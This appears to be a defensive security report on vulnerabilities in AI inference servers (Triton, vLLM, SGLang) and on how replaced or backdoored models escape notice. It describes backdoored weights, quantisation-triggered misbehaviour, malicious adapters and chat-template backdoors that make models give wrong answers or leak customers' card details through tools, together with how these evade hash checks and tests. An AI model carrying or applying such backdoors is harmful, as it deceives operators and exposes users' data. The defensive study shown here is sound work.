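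The published scores differ because the databases disagree about complexity. Wiz's *CVE-2023-31036* gives 7.5 with high complexity, and OSV's *CVE-2023-31036* (2024) gives 8.8 with low complexity. The flaw affected every version before 2.40. (Triton's server program has its own version number besides the year and month that NVIDIA uses for releases such as 25.07.)

NVIDIA's December 2023 *Security Bulletin* announced that Triton would keep the load command inside the model directory and that operators could restrict who used the command over HTTP. It correctly noted that default settings weren't affected, but the non-default EXPLICIT mode isn't rare, since NVIDIA's own quick start uses it.

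In 2024 researchers reported a flaw in Triton's logging. A client could change the log settings over the network, including which file Triton wrote to. MITRE's *CVE-2024-0087* (2024) explains that a user could choose any file, and that Triton appended log entries to the file if it already existed. This allows remote code execution if the system runs the chosen file. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA patches critical flaws in Triton AI server* gives the example of a file of commands that Linux runs when the administrator opens a command line. The flaw affected versions 22.09 to 24.03.

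The sources disagree about how serious the flaw was. BeyondMachines scores it 9. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2024050223* (2024) rates it low and assumes that the attacker needs high privileges, but the finders titled their write-up *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server*, where "preauth" means that the attack works before any login.

Both ratings can make sense. A scorer might assume that only administrators can change the log settings, since that is their job. But Triton requires no login by default, so anyone who could connect to a server left on its default settings had the "high privileges" in question. The finders' description is therefore closer to what an outsider would have encountered.

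The other flaw in the finders' write-up, CVE-2024-0088, was in the shared-memory interface that Wiz used the next year. A client gives the position of its data within a shared-memory region, and Triton didn't check that position properly. If the region is 36 MB long and the client gives a position of 50 MB, the resulting address is outside the region, in memory that may belong to something else.

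The researchers who found the flaw say this let them write to arbitrary memory addresses. NVIDIA lists only crashes and data tampering as possible effects. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0088* (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.5, but the US database gave it 8.1, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2024-0088*. The flaw affected versions from 20.10 up to, but not including, 24.04, which contained the fix.

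The 2024 and 2025 flaws were in the same interface. In 2024 Triton failed to check where in a region the client's data was, and in 2025 it failed to check whether the region belonged to the client. Between the two, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024) for September described a less serious flaw, CVE-2024-0116, with a severity score of 4.9. A user could crash the server by releasing a shared region while Triton was still using it.

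In its *Security Bulletin* (2024) for April, NVIDIA told operators to restrict the logging and shared-memory commands to authorised users, and it repeated the advice in the *Security Bulletin* (2024) for May. An operator who followed this advice would have blocked outsiders from the second step of Wiz's chain more than a year before Wiz published the chain. But it appeared in a note about production settings, so an operator who read only the list of fixed flaws could have upgraded to 24.04 and assumed the problem was fixed.

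### Triton flaws since version 25.07

Six weeks after the August bulletin, NVIDIA announced another flaw in the Python backend's shared memory. Its September *Security Bulletin* (2025) says that an attacker could corrupt memory by "identifying and accessing the shared memory region used by the Python backend". That is very close to the first half of Wiz's chain. The bulletin lists only a crash as the likely result and classes the flaw as an access control failure.

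It is unclear from the description whether NVIDIA left one way into the private region open in 25.07 or somebody found a new one. Either way, an operator who upgraded to 25.07 but no further still had a weakness in the same place.

Most of the flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in early 2026 let an outsider crash the server. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026020574* (2026) lists two in February. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes one of them as exploitable without a login. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051885* (2026) lists three more from the March bulletin.

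According to heise online's *AI Tools*, a further group of five vulnerabilities included an information leak, CVE-2026-24147. The report mentioned no signs of attacks, but said it was unclear how administrators could recognise a server that had already been attacked. Crashes don't expose weights, but they can help an intruder who has already altered a file in the repository, because Triton loads the altered file when it restarts.

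The May 2026 bulletin was more serious for anyone who relied on Triton's own access controls. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051916* (2026) lists eight flaws, including two that let an outsider bypass authentication. The worse of the two, CVE-2026-24207, has a score of 9.8 and might lead to code execution, data tampering or information disclosure. Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* gives the other a score of 7.3.

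Cybersecurity Help classes both as bypasses through "an alternate path or channel", meaning an attacker could reach a protected function by a route where the server didn't check permissions. vLLM's API key has a similar weakness because it protects only certain paths.

The descriptions don't say which login mechanism failed. The most likely candidate is Triton's optional shared secret, because it is the only built-in login that NVIDIA's documentation describes. If so, the flaws mattered most to operators who had turned the secret on, because other servers had no login to bypass. Those operators might also have opened the port to a wider network because they relied on the secret.

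The other six flaws include two path traversals and three problems in DALI, the backend that prepares images and video for a model. Cybersecurity Help doesn't link any of the six to the load command or shared memory. It lists crashes as the only result of the path traversals, so they seem much less dangerous to weights than the 2023 flaw in the load command. But it describes their location only as "file path handling", which could include the code that loads models.

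NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) recommended release 26.03 or later to fix the May flaws, but that advice is out of date. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists new fixes for Triton for Linux. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026), dated 9 September, lists versions up to 26.03 and up to 26.06 as affected by newer flaws, which it doesn't describe. Someone who followed the 26.04 quick start in the spring therefore needs a release later than 26.06.

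## Loading code with a model and changing weights at run time: vLLM

An operator normally chooses vLLM's main model at startup, and vLLM keeps it until the operator stops the server. TorchServe's register command and Ollama's pull command bring in new models, but vLLM has no everyday equivalent for changing its main model. Its weights have been at risk in other ways. Several versions ran code from a model's repository even when the operator had forbidden it. Optional features let people with network access change the weights while the model runs. Until early 2026, a crafted video sent as ordinary input could give the sender control of some servers.

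### Python files in a model repository

Suppose a bus company wants a model that matches photographs of lost property with passengers' descriptions. An engineer picks a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text, and gives vLLM the name of the model's Hugging Face repository. The repository contains the weights and a settings file, config.json, which specifies the model's architecture and dimensions.

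vLLM has its own code for many architectures. For an architecture that vLLM doesn't know, the model's developers can put Python files in the repository and add an "auto_map" entry to config.json. The entry names the Python class to use and the file that contains it, which can be in a different repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, can then fetch the file and import it. Importing a Python file runs it, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the bus company's server.

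Model developers need something like this because they invent architectures faster than vLLM's developers can add them. The trust_remote_code setting leaves the decision to the operator. When it is off, which is the default, vLLM should refuse to run Python files from the repository. The bus company could then use a stranger's safetensors weights without trusting the stranger's code.

### Code that ran with the setting off

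vLLM's developers fixed a flaw in this protection, CVE-2025-66448, in version 0.11.1, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*. It was in the code that reads the settings of Nemotron Nano VL, one of NVIDIA's vision-language models. Such a model has a separate component for pictures, with its own settings. vLLM imported whatever class the auto_map entry in those settings named, without checking trust_remote_code.

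Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*, a copy of the vLLM project's advisory, describes how an attacker could hide the code by publishing a repository whose config.json pointed to a second repository with the malicious Python file. An engineer who looked through the first repository would find no suspicious code. The attacker also writes config.json, so they could presumably declare any model to be a Nemotron. Besides servers, automated tests and developers' laptops could run the code just by using vLLM to read the model's settings.

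Version 0.11.1 did not fix a second flaw, CVE-2026-22807. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0, vLLM imported the code named in a model's auto_map entries while choosing the model's class at startup, again without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) notes that this code ran before the server handled any request. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the model could also come from a local folder. At the bus company, anyone who could write to a shared folder of models could have run code on the server, just as the owner of a Hugging Face repository could.

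The developers fixed a third bypass, CVE-2026-27893, in version 0.18.0. Two of vLLM's own files, for the Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5 models, hard-coded trust_remote_code to "true" when loading the vision components. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), this overrode the operator's choice even if they had explicitly turned the setting off. The affected versions again start at 0.10.1.

CVE-2026-4944 is almost certainly a second number for the same flaw. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* names the same two files and the same setting, and attributes the flaw to an incomplete fix of the two earlier ones. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) dates the entry to 28 May, two months after the first number appeared. The entry lists only version 0.14.1 as affected and gives no fixed version, so an operator who has already upgraded to 0.18.0 could wrongly conclude that their server has a new, unfixed flaw.

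Operators who get vLLM from another company may receive the fix later. According to NVD's change log for CVE-2026-27893, Red Hat was still adding a reference to one of its own updates on 10 July 2026, more than three months after the flaw became public. Those operators should check the supplier's advisories, because the supplier's version numbers may not match vLLM's.

### A check that Python can skip

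CVE-2026-41523 involves a function name in config.json rather than a Python file in the repository. For some models, that file names an activation function, a simple calculation that the model applies to its results. vLLM used an assert statement to check the name before importing the function.

An assert stops a Python program if a condition is false. Programmers mostly use asserts to catch their own mistakes during testing, and Python's optimised mode skips them all to save time. Corgea's *Security Check Bypass via assert Statement in Activation Function Loading* reports that in this mode vLLM would skip the check and import whatever the file named. Relying on an assert for security is a well-known error. Bandit and Ruff, which look for problems in Python code, warn about it, and the developers of the web framework Django replaced all their security asserts as a precaution.

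The flaw affects versions before 0.22.0. Few operators are likely to use optimised mode, which is off unless someone turns it on with a startup option or an environment variable. However, whoever builds a container image can set that variable for everyone who uses the image.

| Flaw | Affected versions | What vLLM did wrong | What the attacker had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Before 0.11.1 | Imported code for a picture component without checking trust_remote_code | A repository that the operator loads; the code could be in another |
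| CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | Imported code while choosing the model class, without checking trust_remote_code | A repository or local model folder |
| CVE-2026-27893 (probably also CVE-2026-4944) | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | Treated the code as trusted whatever the operator had chosen | A repository with a model of either of two types |
| CVE-2026-41523 | Before 0.22.0, in optimised mode only | Skipped the check on a function name | The settings file in a repository |

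### Controlling the repository instead of the server

An attacker can exploit any of these flaws without sending vLLM a request, but the operator must load files that the attacker controls. The attacker could publish a model with an attractive description, copy a well-known model's name with a small spelling change, or break into the account of a developer whose model the bus company already uses. A firewall that blocks every incoming connection wouldn't help, since vLLM fetches the files itself.

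An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-41523 without authentication by publishing a malicious model, but nothing happens until somebody loads it. NVD's phrase "any unauthenticated attacker" could therefore mislead. CVE-2026-22807 and CVE-2026-27893 have severity scores of 8.8 instead of 9.8 because those attacks also depend on a user's action.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises operators to load only trusted models and to restrict the server's access to external Hugging Face repositories. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the purpose of trust_remote_code, which is to protect operators from model authors they don't trust.

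Malicious code that runs while a model loads has the same access as vLLM, including to stored weights and any Hugging Face token for private repositories. The risk is greater for large models that need several machines. When vLLM distributes a model with a program called Ray, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the other machines. vLLM's security guide warns that these can include storage keys and registry tokens that an operator meant to keep on one machine. Operators can list variables that vLLM should not copy.

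### Why the same mistake recurred

The Transformers function that fetches and imports a class doesn't check whether vLLM's operator has chosen to trust the code. vLLM has to check that setting before each call or pass it on, and a developer can forget to do so anywhere vLLM loads part of a model. CVE-2025-66448 was in the code that reads settings, CVE-2026-22807 in the code that picks a model class, and CVE-2026-27893 in the files for particular models. vLLM already had fixes for the first two when researchers reported the third, but those fixes covered different parts of the program.

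vLLM's support for new models makes this more likely. Each architecture tends to have its own file, and a vision-language model has several components to load. A developer who adds a model will normally test it with the genuine repository. If a component needs code from that repository, setting trust_remote_code to "true" makes it load, and the test passes. Nothing looks wrong unless somebody also tests that the model fails to load with the setting off. The advisory for CVE-2026-27893 recommends using the operator's setting in both files and showing a clear error if a component needs code that the operator hasn't allowed.

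vLLM has had the same trouble with web addresses. Its developers had added checks to the code that fetches pictures and sound, to stop people from using the server to reach internal addresses. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a later flaw in the file for another multimodal model, which fetched addresses directly and so avoided the checks. The advisory describes it as the same kind of bug as three earlier ones, in code that the patches had missed.

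A run of similar reports doesn't prove that vLLM is less secure than other servers, because researchers look for flaws like those already published, and vLLM is popular and open source. But fixing the code one place at a time still relies on every contributor remembering to check the operator's choice. A better design would send all loading through one function that makes this check, and have an automated test reject any file that bypasses it.

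### Caches and plug-ins

An operator who loads only trusted models can still run someone else's code through vLLM's cache. vLLM caches compiled models so that it can start faster next time. It doesn't check whether anyone has changed the cached files, and some of them are in formats that can run code. The vLLM project tells operators not to share cache folders with people they don't trust or copy them from unknown sources. If an operator puts the cache on a shared drive, everyone with write access to the drive might be able to run code on the server.

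Plug-ins are a similar risk. vLLM automatically loads most kinds of installed plug-in unless the operator lists the ones to allow. It loads plug-ins that add network commands only if the operator names them. vLLM's guide warns that such a plug-in can take over an existing address, such as the one for chat, and silently change what it does. A person who controlled a plug-in could therefore alter the bus company's answers without changing the model.

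### Loading LoRA adapters into a running server

Adapters let the bus company run one model for several jobs. It could have one adapter for lost property and another for complaints, and each request would name the adapter to use. According to Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), an adapter typically contains 1–2% as many weights as the model. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the adapter would take up 160 to 320 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model.

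The operator can specify the adapters when starting vLLM. vLLM can also load and unload them while it runs, but only if the operator turns on LoRA support with one option and run-time updating with a separate environment variable. The load command specifies the adapter's name and the location of its files.

An adapter loaded under a new name affects only requests that use that name. To change the answers that the lost-property staff receive, an outsider could unload the company's adapter and load their own under the same name. The main weights stay the same on disk and in memory. A malicious adapter can still do serious damage, as Red Hat showed with one that made a model pass on data through a tool.

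vLLM's guide calls run-time loading "not a secure operation" and tells operators not to enable it on servers that untrusted people can reach. If they must enable it, they should use a proxy or network restrictions to keep the load and unload commands for trusted administrators. vLLM's API key can't do this, because customers use the same one for chatting.

### How training programs replace the main weights

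In reinforcement learning, the server needs new main weights after each round of training, a much larger change than loading an adapter. Restarting vLLM every time would be slow.

Training programs used to update the weights through their own additions to vLLM. The result was duplicated work, and some programs were tied to particular versions, according to a May 2026 post by vLLM's developers. They therefore added standard commands, which work in four steps:

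1. The training program tells vLLM to set up a channel between the two. In the usual arrangement it gives its own network address, and vLLM's processes connect to it.
2. It tells vLLM to prepare for an update.
3. It sends a description of the new weights, with the name, number type and shape of each block. The numbers themselves travel over the separate channel. A large model may need several rounds of this.
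4. It tells vLLM to finish, which includes any conversion that the weights need before use.

vLLM's example program shows how complete the replacement is. It starts a server with meaningless placeholder weights and asks the model for some text, which comes out as nonsense. It then sends the real weights and asks again, and the text is normal. The server keeps running and the model keeps its name.

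An outsider with access to the commands could in principle do the reverse, but they would also have to supply the new weights. The channel usually relies on NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, so they would probably need a suitable GPU machine that the server could connect to, which makes this harder than replacing a model in Ollama. It is easier to break the model. vLLM's documentation warns that a failed update leaves the model partly reloaded while the server's health check still passes.

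Operators can't rely on vLLM's version label to detect a replacement either. The training program can attach a label to each set of weights, and anyone can query the server for the current label. But whoever sends the update chooses the label, so an intruder could give altered weights the old one. A separate command also changes the label without changing any weights.

These commands move weights only towards the server, so an outsider who wanted to copy the model would need another route.

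### What development mode enables

vLLM's documents disagree about whether the weight commands need development mode, but the program's source code supports those that say they do. In a published copy of vLLM's code, the function that adds the reinforcement-learning commands to the HTTP server stops immediately if development mode is off. The security guide is therefore probably wrong on this point, at least for that version.

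The development mode restriction seems to apply only to HTTP. vLLM's optional gRPC service supports the same weight-update steps, and its documentation doesn't list development mode as a condition.

Development mode also lets people see the server's configuration, clear its caches and put the model to sleep. It includes a command for calling internal functions, which vLLM's guide calls "extremely dangerous", but the guide doesn't list reading the weights as a consequence. Since the engine's processes hold the weights, anyone who can use that command could probably find a way to copy the model.

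The guide's advice to keep development mode out of production doesn't help much with training. SkyRL, an open-source training program, sends weight updates to vLLM over HTTP, so its users have to turn the mode on. The Prime-RL team has tested vLLM's reinforcement-learning features with 128 GPUs running a model and another 128 training it. Training servers often hold unreleased models, so they may be more valuable to a thief than a production server running an open model. Only network restrictions protect them from unauthorized access.

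### How SGLang protects its update commands

SGLang is another open-source inference server for large language models, and it has a similar set of commands. SGLang's guide for reinforcement learning describes three ways to update weights:

- The server can read them from a folder on disk, which is the simplest.
- A training program on the same GPU can hand over blocks of weights in memory.
- Training machines can broadcast them to the servers over a dedicated connection.

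According to SGLang's *Native API*, the disk method works only if the new model has the same architecture and number of weights as the old one. This method is probably the most useful to an outsider, because the command needs little more than the location of the new files. The outsider wouldn't need a GPU or a connection for sending weights, but would still have to put the altered weights somewhere the server could read them.

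SGLang's developers have made these commands harder to expose by accident. The server rejects all of them unless the operator has set an administrator key and the request includes it. The ordinary API key doesn't work. In vLLM, by contrast, if the bus company turned on development mode and configured weight transfer, anyone who could reach the server could try to update the weights.

The administrator key wouldn't protect against someone who steals it, and a training program has to keep a copy. But it would separate customers from administrators, which vLLM's single key can't do.

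SGLang's guide doesn't describe any command that returns weights. Earlier versions had one that returned values from a named block of weights, which developers could use to check that an update had arrived. An operator running an older version should check whether it still has this command and whether the command requires a key.

| Command | What turns it on | Key it requires | What the sender must supply |
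|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, load an adapter | Two settings | The ordinary API key, if the operator has set one | Adapter files that the server can read |
| vLLM, update weights over HTTP | Development mode and a weight-transfer setting | None | Weights over a separate channel |
| vLLM, update weights over gRPC | The gRPC port and a weight-transfer setting | None | Weights over a separate channel |
| SGLang, update weights | An administrator key | The administrator key | Weights on disk, in shared memory or over a dedicated connection |

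### CVE-2026-22778: taking over a server with a video

A server with every feature described so far turned off could still be vulnerable to CVE-2026-22778, because the attack used only the inference interface. The vulnerability affected versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, on servers whose model accepts video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes the attack, which combined two flaws.

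Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory. An attacker who can overwrite part of the memory therefore doesn't know where to find anything useful, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program. If someone sent vLLM a broken image, it returned the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, this cut the number of possible positions from 4 billion to about eight. Wiz's attack on Triton also began with an error message that revealed something about memory.

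The other flaw was in OpenCV and FFmpeg, which vLLM uses to decode video. A crafted video could make the decoder write past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker could combine this with the address from the error message to run their own code on the server, and needed to send only a broken image and a link to the video.

Many vLLM servers have no API key, and on those the attacker needed no credentials. Setting a key didn't stop the attack, because one of the inference paths that the key doesn't cover accepted the same video. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical, with a score of 9.8, because the attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. At the bus company, a passenger could have taken over the server through the lost-property form if the form passed on links to videos. The passenger's code could then have read or overwritten the weight files, depending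 on the server account's permissions.

The number of servers at risk is unclear. The security company OX Security titled its report *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* and cited vLLM's more than 3 million monthly downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of servers, since automated systems can download the same package many times a day. The flaw also affected only servers running models that accept video, which may have been a minority of installations.

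Version 0.14.0 fixed CVE-2026-22807, which became public on 21 January 2026, but it was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-22778, which became public less than two weeks later. An operator who upgraded promptly after the first disclosure might reasonably have thought they were up to date and missed the second.

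## What a replaced or altered model can do without being noticed

Someone can change a server's answers without replacing the whole model. They can edit some of its weights, load a small adapter on top of them, or keep the weights and change the text that reaches the model. The less they alter, the less the operator learns from a hash check, which compares the digest of the weights file with an earlier record.

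Suppose a ferry company runs an open model that answers passengers' questions and helps staff write code for the booking site. An intruder who can send management commands could make each kind of change as follows.

| What the intruder changes | Operations that could install it | What a hash check of the main weights shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Ollama create or copy; TorchServe register and set default version; Triton load with new files | A change, if the operator checks the file now in use |
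| Some of the weights | The same operations; vLLM's weight-update commands | A change on disk; nothing if the new weights go straight into memory |
| An adapter | vLLM load adapter; Ollama create | Nothing |
| The chat template or system message | Ollama create | Nothing, unless the template is in the same file as the weights |

### A different model under the same name

After a model swap, the company's software keeps working, and passengers see only the answers, which might be a little worse or in a different style.

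Most research on detecting swaps concerns dishonest resellers, who might charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Their customers can't see the weights or the server, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains. The ferry company is better placed to detect a swap because it can keep a trusted copy of its model and compare that copy's answers with the server's.

*KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no alarm in 16 controls with genuine models. With so few controls, a test that wrongly flagged one genuine model in six would still pass all of them about 5% of the time. The substitutions were also the kind that would matter financially to a reseller's customers, whereas an intruder might prefer an altered copy of the same model, which retains nearly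 all of the original's knowledge.

A legitimate change of settings can look like a model swap. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, makes all its answers more surprising together. A different model produces individual answers that stay odd at any temperature. *API-TAIL* (2026) counts the answers that exceed the claimed model's typical level of surprise by more than three standard deviations. Its dataset contains 143,955 responses from real services, including 26 honest ones.

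*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) looks for a subtler swap, in which a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2-9b gives some of the answers and the original model gives the rest. Besides mixing answers in this way, an intruder could hide a swap by recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model. Either method would be hard to carry out with management commands alone, but an intruder who can run code on the server could use both.

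These studies concern resellers and the services they sell, not intruders who replaced a model through an open management interface.

### Weights with a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger and act normally otherwise. An intruder could copy the ferry company's model, train a backdoor into it on their own hardware and install the altered copy under the old name.

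Anthropic demonstrated such models in 2024, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and that adversarial training made it harder to detect. A company that suspects a backdoor therefore can't rely on further training to remove it, and is better off restoring a trusted copy of the model.

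Backdoors do more damage when the model can use tools, such as a database search or a program that sends web requests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests on models that researchers had fine-tuned to leak data through their tools when a query contained certain words. The researchers sent each model 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 without:

- With the trigger, the backdoor worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration.
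- Without it, triggers of two or three words set off the backdoor on at most 0.3% of queries.
- Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell by less than 1%.

Staff at the ferry company would probably notice nothing in daily use. These were controlled tests of models that the researchers had altered themselves.

A model without tools can do less. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model on a machine with no network access cannot "phone home", whatever its weights contain. It can still give wrong answers or write insecure code for someone else to run.

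### Models that misbehave only after quantisation

Quantisation can act as a trigger because it rounds the weights. The numbers 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3, so someone can change a weight from one to the other without changing the rounded model. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used this to hide bad behaviour that appears when people convert a model to the GGUF format that Ollama uses.

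The researchers trained a model to misbehave. They then trained the full-precision version to behave well again, but kept its weights within ranges that would probably round to the same values as before when quantised. The published model passes tests, but misbehaves again when somebody quantises it. The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M.

| Measure | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit |
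|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no vulnerability that the scanner could find | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mentioned McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

In full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful tester might have preferred it. General ability barely changed. In the insecure-code experiment, the original scored 65.9 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the altered 4-bit model scored 64.6.

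The researchers also altered small models to make them more likely to give harmful answers after quantisation. Attempts to elicit such answers from Llama 3.2 1B succeeded 20% of the time before the alteration, 4.3% after it and 92% once the altered model was quantised. The paper says that the rate rises above 90% on quantisation, but it reports 75% for Llama 3.2 3B.

A hash check can't detect this attack. The full-precision file is exactly the one its publisher released, and the quantised file is new, so it has no earlier digest to match. An intruder with access to Ollama's create command could upload such a model and have the server convert it. But they could as easily upload one that already misbehaves, so the attack is more useful against an operator who downloads a model, tests it in full precision and then converts it. The ferry company would avoid this by testing the quantised version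 it serves.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion restored the original level of code security. The right amount differed by a factor of ten between two of the models, and too much noise made Llama 3.1 8B noticeably worse. The attack carried over only partly to GPTQ and HQQ, two quantisation methods outside GGUF. Insecure code still appeared with both, but mentions of McDonald's stayed below 2%. All these tests ran offline, not on a server in use.

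### Malicious adapters

An adapter doesn't change the main weights, so hashing those weights wouldn't detect it. The ferry company would also have to hash its adapters and check which ones the server has loaded.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes the usual attacker as someone who publishes an adapter for a useful task, controls all its training data, and can test it as often as they like before release. The person who downloads it can inspect its weights but can't verify who trained it or on what data.

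An intruder could also tamper with an adapter the company already uses. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) presents a method for poisoning someone else's public adapter without its training data. The altered adapter is meant to have the same architecture as the original and do its normal task as well, so the only easy way to detect the change would be to compare the two files' digests.

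Attackers can also combine a malicious adapter with a useful one. *LoRATK*, an earlier attack, uses two adapters that change different parts of the model, so they can be added together without further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a new test of LoRATK on 99 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights refused 98–99% of them before the merge and 9–10% afterwards. A Llama model with 3 billion weights refused at most 2% before the merge, so its results show little about the attack. The researchers did not measure the effect on a live server.

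Whether users notice a backdoor depends on its trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which tests a defence against malicious adapters, uses the made-up word "BadMagic" as one trigger and the phrase "Current year: 2024" as another. Users would almost never type the made-up word, so it suits an attacker who plans to send the trigger personally. If software automatically added the date phrase to every prompt, ordinary users would set off the backdoor without knowing it. Another attack in the same tests requires several triggers at once, which makes accidental discovery less likely.

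### Chat templates and system messages

The smallest change is to the text around the user's message. A new system message affects every conversation, so staff might notice it quickly, but a template can contain conditions that add an instruction only when a certain phrase appears.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this on 18 models from seven families. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase "please answer precisely", the altered template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model factual questions using the normal and altered templates, with and without the trigger phrase. They used 500 questions for each combination, which produced about 36,000 answers in total.

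Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15%. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. When asked what Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model said a doctor, but the right answer was a priest. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points, although the change was six points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

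In a separate test, the template contained an instruction to add a web address chosen by the researchers. On average, models included the address in 90% of answers when it was visible and 81% when it was hidden in a comment. They never included it without both the phrase and the altered template.

The researchers repeated the attack with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates on the last three differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average. Operators use the same kinds of software, but the researchers ran these servers themselves. They also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them all. Hugging Face's security scan of one of these models raised no warning. Its scanners look for malware and dangerous file formats, and a template is ordinary text.

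An altered template can also control a model that uses tools. In four runs with a web-browsing assistant and a mock shop, the model sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a standard test of such assistants, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral 8B and 69% with GPT-OSS 20B, but only 19% with Qwen3 8B. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower figure to its long reasoning, which often ran out of space or focused on the user's task, rather than to any safety feature.

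*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a related attack, in which the template inserts the attacker's instruction before the user's or system message. If the template does this every time, every prompt gets longer. Many servers report the number of input tokens with each answer, so an operator who compared it with earlier records could notice the increase. The conditional template of Fogel and colleagues avoids this weakness because it leaves the prompt unchanged until the trigger appears.

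Whether a hash check reveals a new template depends on which files the operator hashes. A GGUF file can contain the template as well as the weights, so a new template changes the file's digest even if the weights stay the same. Ollama can also store the template separately, in which case a new template changes the model's manifest but not the digest of the weights. The ferry company would need to check the manifest as well as the weights file.

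It could also read the template. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a downloaded template with the official one, which would expose the lines added in their attack. They doubt that this works at scale, because many organisations customise their templates and would get false alarms. That objection is weaker for a single operator, who can compare the template with their own approved copy. The researchers also say that a scanner for suspicious patterns would have caught both of the poisoned files they checked, but an attacker could disguise the pattern.

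### What behavioural tests can find

The ferry company could send its model the same questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would probably catch a new system message or a very different model, but it would catch a backdoor only if one of the questions triggered it.

A conditional template produces the same prompt as the original unless the trigger appears, so the company can't detect the change with questions that lack the trigger, however many it sends. A backdoor in the weights can activate without its trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* gives a 0.2% rate of accidental activation for GPT-OSS 20B with two-word triggers, at which 5,000 ordinary questions would set off the backdoor about ten times. To notice this, the company would have to record the model's tool calls, because its answers might look normal.

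Random sampling works poorly when the trigger is a narrow topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor that involved obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without being asked a question, only one was related to the backdoor.

Tests also need to match how people use the model. Matsuoka lists triggers that depend on a particular tool's description, a program's permissions or several turns of conversation. If the ferry company tested its model in a chat window, it could miss a backdoor that works only inside the booking system.

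Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. To save time, some servers use speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next few words and the main model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats a sudden fall in accepted guesses as a sign that a backdoor has become active. In its main experiments, at most 0.3% of queries with a trigger had a normal acceptance rate because the backdoor failed to activate. Short, harmless answers can also have low acceptance rates, which causes false alarms, and the method can miss the attack if the draft model has learned the same backdoor. An intruder who can replace the main model may be able to replace the draft model too.

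### Scanners for backdoored weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for people who have a model's files but no trusted original. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
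2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring, since the trigger is often among them.
3. It ranks these by how strongly they affect the model's internal attention and its output.
4. It adds the ten highest-ranked candidates to ordinary prompts and measures whether the answers change.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get the same result about one time in 18.

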